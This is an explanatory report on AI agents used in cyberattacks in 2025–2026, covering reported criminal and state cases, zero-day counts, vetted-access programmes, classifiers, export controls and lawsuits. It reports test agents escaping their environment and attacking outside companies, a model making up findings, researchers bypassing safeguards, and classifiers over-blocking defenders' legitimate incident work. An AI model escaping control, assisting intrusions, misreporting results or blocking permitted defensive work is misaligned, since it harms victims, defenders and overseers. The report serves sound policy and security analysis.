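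The test conditions most closely resemble those of professional security testers. Some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without cyber classifiers, and their work requires agents to attack real systems within an agreed scope. These agents may also need a network connection to their targets, so their network access can't be blocked completely. In August, Anthropic said it was still developing rules for these partners.

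## How attackers have used agents

The test agents of July 2026 attacked outsiders without anyone intending it, but criminals and state-backed groups have deliberately used agents for attacks since at least 2025. The table lists seven publicly reported cases of deliberate use, starting with the one in which people did the most work themselves.

| Case | Made public | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
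| A zero-day exploit | May 2026 | Planned the attack and would have launched it |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | August 2025 | Directed the operation but left some decisions to the model |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | June 2026 | Gave short, vague instructions |
| Espionage against about 30 targets | November 2025 | Chose the targets and approved a few major steps |
| Theft of thousands of login details | September 2026 | Set up the agents |
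| Attacks on 1,200 websites | October 2026 | Started the agents and paid for them |
| Attacks that exploited newly patched flaws | November 2026 | Set up the system |

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell models or security services. Google sells both, since it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for paying clients. A report of an alarming attack can advertise a capable model or a protective service, although it also embarrasses the company whose model the attackers used. These companies know only about the attackers they noticed, who may be more careless than the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, not as typical misuse. Such reports can show that a kind of attack has happened, but not how often.

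### A zero-day exploit that a model probably wrote

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration program. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many systems at once. Google reported the flaw to the program's makers, who fixed it.

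Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was Gemini. Its published evidence is mostly the style of the exploit code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This style is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the script. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a type of error that models detect more readily than older scanning tools do. This makes discovery by a model plausible but doesn't confirm it.

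The exploit may never have worked against a victim. Google writes that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use", while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use.

### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped to break into networks, chose which data to take, and analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand.

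The ransom note that Anthropic published is a simulation, which its staff wrote after studying files from the real operation. Anthropic named no victims and did not say in its summary whether any of them paid. It is also hard to tell how much the criminal delegated to Claude. In August, Anthropic stressed that Claude had made strategic as well as tactical decisions. In November, when contrasting this case with a more automated one, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true, but Anthropic published no logs with either one that readers could use to judge.

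### A novice and his logs

The case of the 14 companies has better evidence, because researchers had the attacker's own records. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker copied his agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. The folder contained records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions, the tools that ran and the models' written reasoning.

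The attacker did nearly all his hacking through Claude. He typically gave it a vague order of a few words, and it worked out how to get into the target and what to take. After each success, it wrote a report that estimated what the stolen data was worth. The logs contain only nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, most of them triggered when he asked how to make money from the data.

He was plainly not an expert at staying hidden, since he once asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education history. The logs show break-ins at at least 14 companies, but nothing in them confirms that he earned any money. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that a novice can break into companies with an agent's help than that a novice can run a profitable criminal business.

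### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published no evidence for this.

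People chose the targets and approved the move from gathering information to attacking, the use of stolen login details, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A shorter article, also titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

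Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers questioned the percentage. The figure is hard to interpret partly because Anthropic does not define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for between about 1 and 14 percent of the time in these examples, but for a much larger share of the decisions to go further into a victim's network, since they made the most important ones.

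Anthropic inferred the automated share partly from the speed and volume of requests. A rate faster than anyone can type shows that a program was sending the requests, but not how many of the decisions mattered. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

The report includes no technical traces of the attack that other defenders could search for in their own records, so outsiders had little to check. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include such traces for a Russian espionage case.

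Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude supplied login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, much as the maintainers of curl had to check reports from AI tools. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

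### From six hours to no human at all

Google's next large case involved even less supervision. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an operation that collected thousands of login details in under six hours. Mandiant traced it to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker built the system during the operation, using a coding chatbot and written instructions, and the agents then handled technical problems on their own.

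News accounts differ on who made the initial break-in. SiliconANGLE writes that the attacker got into an organisation's cloud systems before assembling the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the break-in to agents and includes it in the six hours. The difference matters because getting in is often the hardest part. The number of stolen login details also doesn't show how many still worked or what the attacker did with them.

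Forlini (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The campaign began on 25 September and ran for weeks, and the hacker did no further work after starting the agents. The models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, not counting the hacker's time or any other equipment. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that costs like these fundamentally change the economics of such attacks.

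On 16 November, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the AI watched for newly published security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked systems that had not yet installed the fixes.

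The website campaign had apparently also run without a person, so whether this case was the first depends on what the claim covers. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She said it was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate the whole sequence of finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Somebody still had to build the system, give it access to models and, presumably, choose its targets.

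Google found Russian-language comments in the code, and data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or government. The comments are modest evidence of who ran the system, because attackers can reuse other people's code. Otto's article gives no number of successful break-ins. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the investigation, was more cautious than Google about the finding. He described a system "set up" to get from a published fix to an "attempted break-in".

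### Speed, scale, skill and novelty

The best-supported effect in these cases is greater speed. Besides the six-hour theft, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others took more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. However, the cases lack a measured comparison with human attackers. Anthropic wrote that Claude had surveyed the espionage targets in a fraction of the time a human team would need, but it published no measurement of such a team.

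Fast attempts do not always succeed. The makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Google's analysts also found that the automated tools leave conspicuous traces, so defenders who monitor their systems may notice a faster attack more easily.

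One person can now attack many more organisations, as the website campaign shows. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were already scanning the internet for weak systems before they had language models. But unlike a conventional script, which tries the same thing everywhere, an agent can adapt to each system it reaches. In August 2026, according to Information Age, attackers used language models in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that ran the same print-management software, though the vulnerabilities were already known.

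The evidence on skill is more mixed. Anthropic's September report has the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the novice's logs support a version of that claim. So does a case in Anthropic's August 2025 report, in which a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have made it work without Claude. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a study by Talos, Cisco's security research group, of AI records that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Talos found people of all skill levels using models to develop attacks.

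But the espionage group was well funded and built its own system for directing the agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, the ability to organise models and tools into a working operation, rather than for technical skill. Free frameworks now provide much of this orchestration, so it may not remain a barrier for long. Costello thinks states still have an advantage in long operations against carefully chosen targets, and none of the cases involving a novice or a small criminal group contradicts this.

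The evidence for novelty is the weakest. The espionage campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, and the November system targeted known flaws that had already been fixed. The May exploit used a new flaw, but exploiting it required a password. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions two Chinese undergraduates whose agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, since many plausible findings turn out to be wrong.

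This may reflect which models attackers had more than what agents can do. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the cyberattacks described in its September report, which covers activity up to August 2026. Attackers who get stronger models may find more new flaws, as evaluators' agents already have.

### Google's count of exploited zero-days

The number of zero-days that attackers use has risen sharply. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives Google's annual totals up to 2025, and Otto gives the more recent monthly figures.

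| Period | Exploited zero-days | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Earlier months of 2026 | not given | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 400 months, so August was probably not a random fluctuation around the earlier rate. But zero-days are not independent, because one group may use several in the same campaign, and one month is not enough to establish a trend. The total for 2023, before attackers had capable agents, was also higher than the total for either of the next two years.

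The zero-day count also depends on detection, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that it may miss some cases and revise its figures as it learns of older ones. It counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, so the AI-written exploit from May would not count if Google stopped it before anyone used it.

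Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Greig writes in *Google* (2026), an article about the report, that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities of all kinds from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. Google attributes the rise to faster attacks on known, high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

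Its own numbers fit this explanation less well than expected. If attacks on known flaws were driving the rise, the share of zero-days should have fallen, but it barely changed. In 2025, zero-days made up 71 percent of the total (90 of 127). Eleven a month from January to July, plus 22 in August, make about 99 of the 141, or 70 percent. The comparison is rough because Google published the August figure in a later report, and the two counts may follow different rules.

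Attackers also had more known flaws to choose from. Public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because researchers and software makers were using AI to look for them. In one of Google's examples, a research company's agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week. Greig does not say whether any of them used AI.

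## Who is given access, and on what conditions

An attacker who uses a commercial model depends on the company that runs it. The company can keep the model off the market, close accounts, filter requests or train the model to refuse them. These measures also affect defenders, because much of their work looks the same as an attacker's.

### From a test result to a release

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. At the next level, "Critical", it also needs them during development.

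Someone still has to decide whether a test result meets the definition. For example, people could disagree about whether Zero Energy, the hardened but flawed network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every run, counts as reasonably well defended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's threshold decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes": scores go up with each model, and the company then decides whether the new one has crossed a line. The complaint is about biology and autonomy rather than cyberattacks, and Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions were good, but wants to know what score would have triggered the biology threshold. If companies published that score before testing, outsiders could at least check that the decision followed from the result.

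Anthropic released its strongest cyber models in stages. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans for a general release and said it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations added in June included power, water and healthcare companies.

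On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only approved organisations could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. What a customer can do with the model therefore depends on which safeguards Anthropic applies to that customer's account.

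### Refusals, classifiers and stored records

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It adds no software, but anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can often train the refusals away.

The cyber classifiers that evaluators often switch off in tests are separate, smaller models that screen requests and outputs. When one of Fable 5's classifiers detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive tasks with the classifiers on, although nobody tried to evade them in that test. Separately, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule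 out such techniques, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

Account monitoring can reveal attacks that are spread over many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to allow this monitoring, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses these records only for safety and logs every time an employee looks at them. Keeping the records is still a real drawback for customers with confidential data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns companies that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" have become adjacent ideas.

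### One request, two purposes

A maintainer with 200 bug reports might ask a model whether a flaw in a piece of code is exploitable to decide what to fix first, while an intruder might ask in the same words to find a way in. The difference lies in who owns the system and what the person does next, and a classifier can't detect either.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

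In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful. At a lenient setting, a classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of the others, so it misses 100 harmful requests and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. At a strict setting, it catches 99 percent and blocks 5 percent, so it misses only 10 harmful requests but blocks 49,950 harmless ones. For each additional harmful request it stops, the strict setting blocks about 444 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a single attack could shut down a hospital, though most users whose harmless requests are blocked will never know what that helped prevent.

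Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions fell back to Opus 4.8. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so fewer than 5 percent of sessions were disrupted unnecessarily. However, the figure is an average over all users. If 3 percent of sessions were security work, and all of those and 1 percent of the rest triggered the classifiers, the overall rate would be about 4 percent, but security professionals would lose the stronger model in every session.

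### Hugging Face's investigators

Over-blocking did its most visible harm after OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, leaving the company with a record of more than 17,000 events to analyse. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands and exploit code. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. A Hugging Face engineer observed that the attacker had no usage policy to follow, while commercial models' policies had obstructed the investigation.

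Running the model locally also kept the attack records inside the company. SANS Internet Storm Center advises security teams to try their chosen model on real malicious files before an emergency, and to keep an open-weight model ready. Fast approval for vetted defenders would help too, but a company can't wait even two days for it during a break-in.

### Vetted access

Both Anthropic and OpenAI relax their classifiers for people who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI was the first to move towards doing this at scale. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals verify their identity on a web page and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands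 its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved uses include security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. OpenAI offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a smaller group of vetted security companies and researchers. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to restrict requests that could cause real harm, even from approved users.

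Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
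| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must, among other things, run background checks, control its outgoing network connections, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. In most cases, Anthropic also stores members' data to look for misuse. It warns members that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

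These conditions are easier for established companies to meet. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs, among other proofs, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certifications. Independent penetration testers cannot get Red Team Access. There is some reason for this strictness, because identity checks cannot establish what applicants will do with the model, but the conditions also exclude part of the profession.

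In August Anthropic began offering a service for people who need only defensive results. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts the model directly and so can't ask it for an exploit. The service suits a hospital's software team, but not a tester hired to prove that a break-in is possible.

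Anthropic has also relaxed some filters for the general public. Fable 5.1 blocks the same kinds of risky exchange as Fable 5, according to Anthropic, but allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

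The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The launch figure of under 5 percent predates this classifier.

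The dispute was partly about how serious a bypass has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale with four criteria: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but comparison with other models is the right test, and other laboratories could repeat the comparison if they had the report.

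### How far behind open-weight models are

These controls don't apply to models that people run on their own computers, so the value of restricted access depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model that performs about as well. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with 100 million tokens per run.

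| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, since DeepSeek's model did worse on the long attack. AISI has few results from simulated networks, so it considers them weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

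The open models were also cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

AISI's main caveat is that these comparisons use closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. The lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack.

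If the 4-to-7-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. Restricting access can thus keep a capability from attackers for months, perhaps longer after a large jump, but not permanently. Defenders benefit only if they use that time to fix vulnerabilities, and by late May patching had already fallen far behind discovery.

Attackers can also mix models. Otto reports that the automated system Google described in November used both frontier and locally hosted models, so closing its commercial accounts might have weakened it without stopping it. However, none of the attacks in Anthropic's September report used Fable or Mythos, which suggests that the company's restrictions had kept at least those attackers away from its strongest models.

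### Who should get the strongest models

Anthropic has made the main case for giving defenders early access. In a draft post it published by accident, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company warned of coming models that would exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". On this view, the people who maintain important software need a head start. Anthropic reports that, besides helping defenders find software flaws, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

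Early access for some defenders puts others at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help to decide which defenders can compete, in a field where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. Anthropic's later programmes and a $35 million fund of model credits for securing open-source software partly address this concern. But Anthropic still sets the terms and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

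OpenAI argued in April for wider release, with tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". It proposed to rely more on verifying users than on restricting what models can do. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because nobody could have known that its investigators would need such a model that week. But approving more accounts gives thieves more to steal, which is presumably why Anthropic requires its members to replace their access keys every week.

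AISI lists benefits of releasing a model's parameters, such as private use, lower costs and safety research that needs direct access to them. But a developer that later discovers a danger can't recall the copies. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, and proposes combining several partial safeguards instead of opposing open release outright.

The case for holding a model back is strongest when its safeguards are not ready, which was Anthropic's position on Mythos Preview in April. The usual objection is that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on. Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, AISI published results showing that GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. This weakens the case for restraint by a single company, but it also supports rules that apply to all developers. Senator Adam Schiff's bill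 would take the decision away from developers by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model.

By October, the two companies' policies had become quite similar in practice. Both offered filtered models to the public, relaxed restrictions for verified users, and reserved the most permissive access for a small group. They differ mainly in how fast they widen access.

### The law in Europe

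The EU's AI Act applies to the companies that make these models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is disputed whether the Act covers incidents like those of July, which happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents attacked real computers, but OpenAI had meant them to stay in a closed environment, so both sides can find support in the text. The exclusion also applies more clearly to the unreleased research model than it would to a model that customers were already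 using.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

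OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The court has not ruled on any of this.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return the money that people lost, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer, but an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

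### US proposals

The United States has no federal law that sets safety conditions for releasing a frontier model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created what Forrester describes as a voluntary framework. Anthropic has promised to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models, and it wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers. The June export controls showed that the government can already stop a release overnight, but export law sets no safety standard for models.

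Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, as happened to Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the lag AISI measured, they would by then match closed models released about a year after the law passed.
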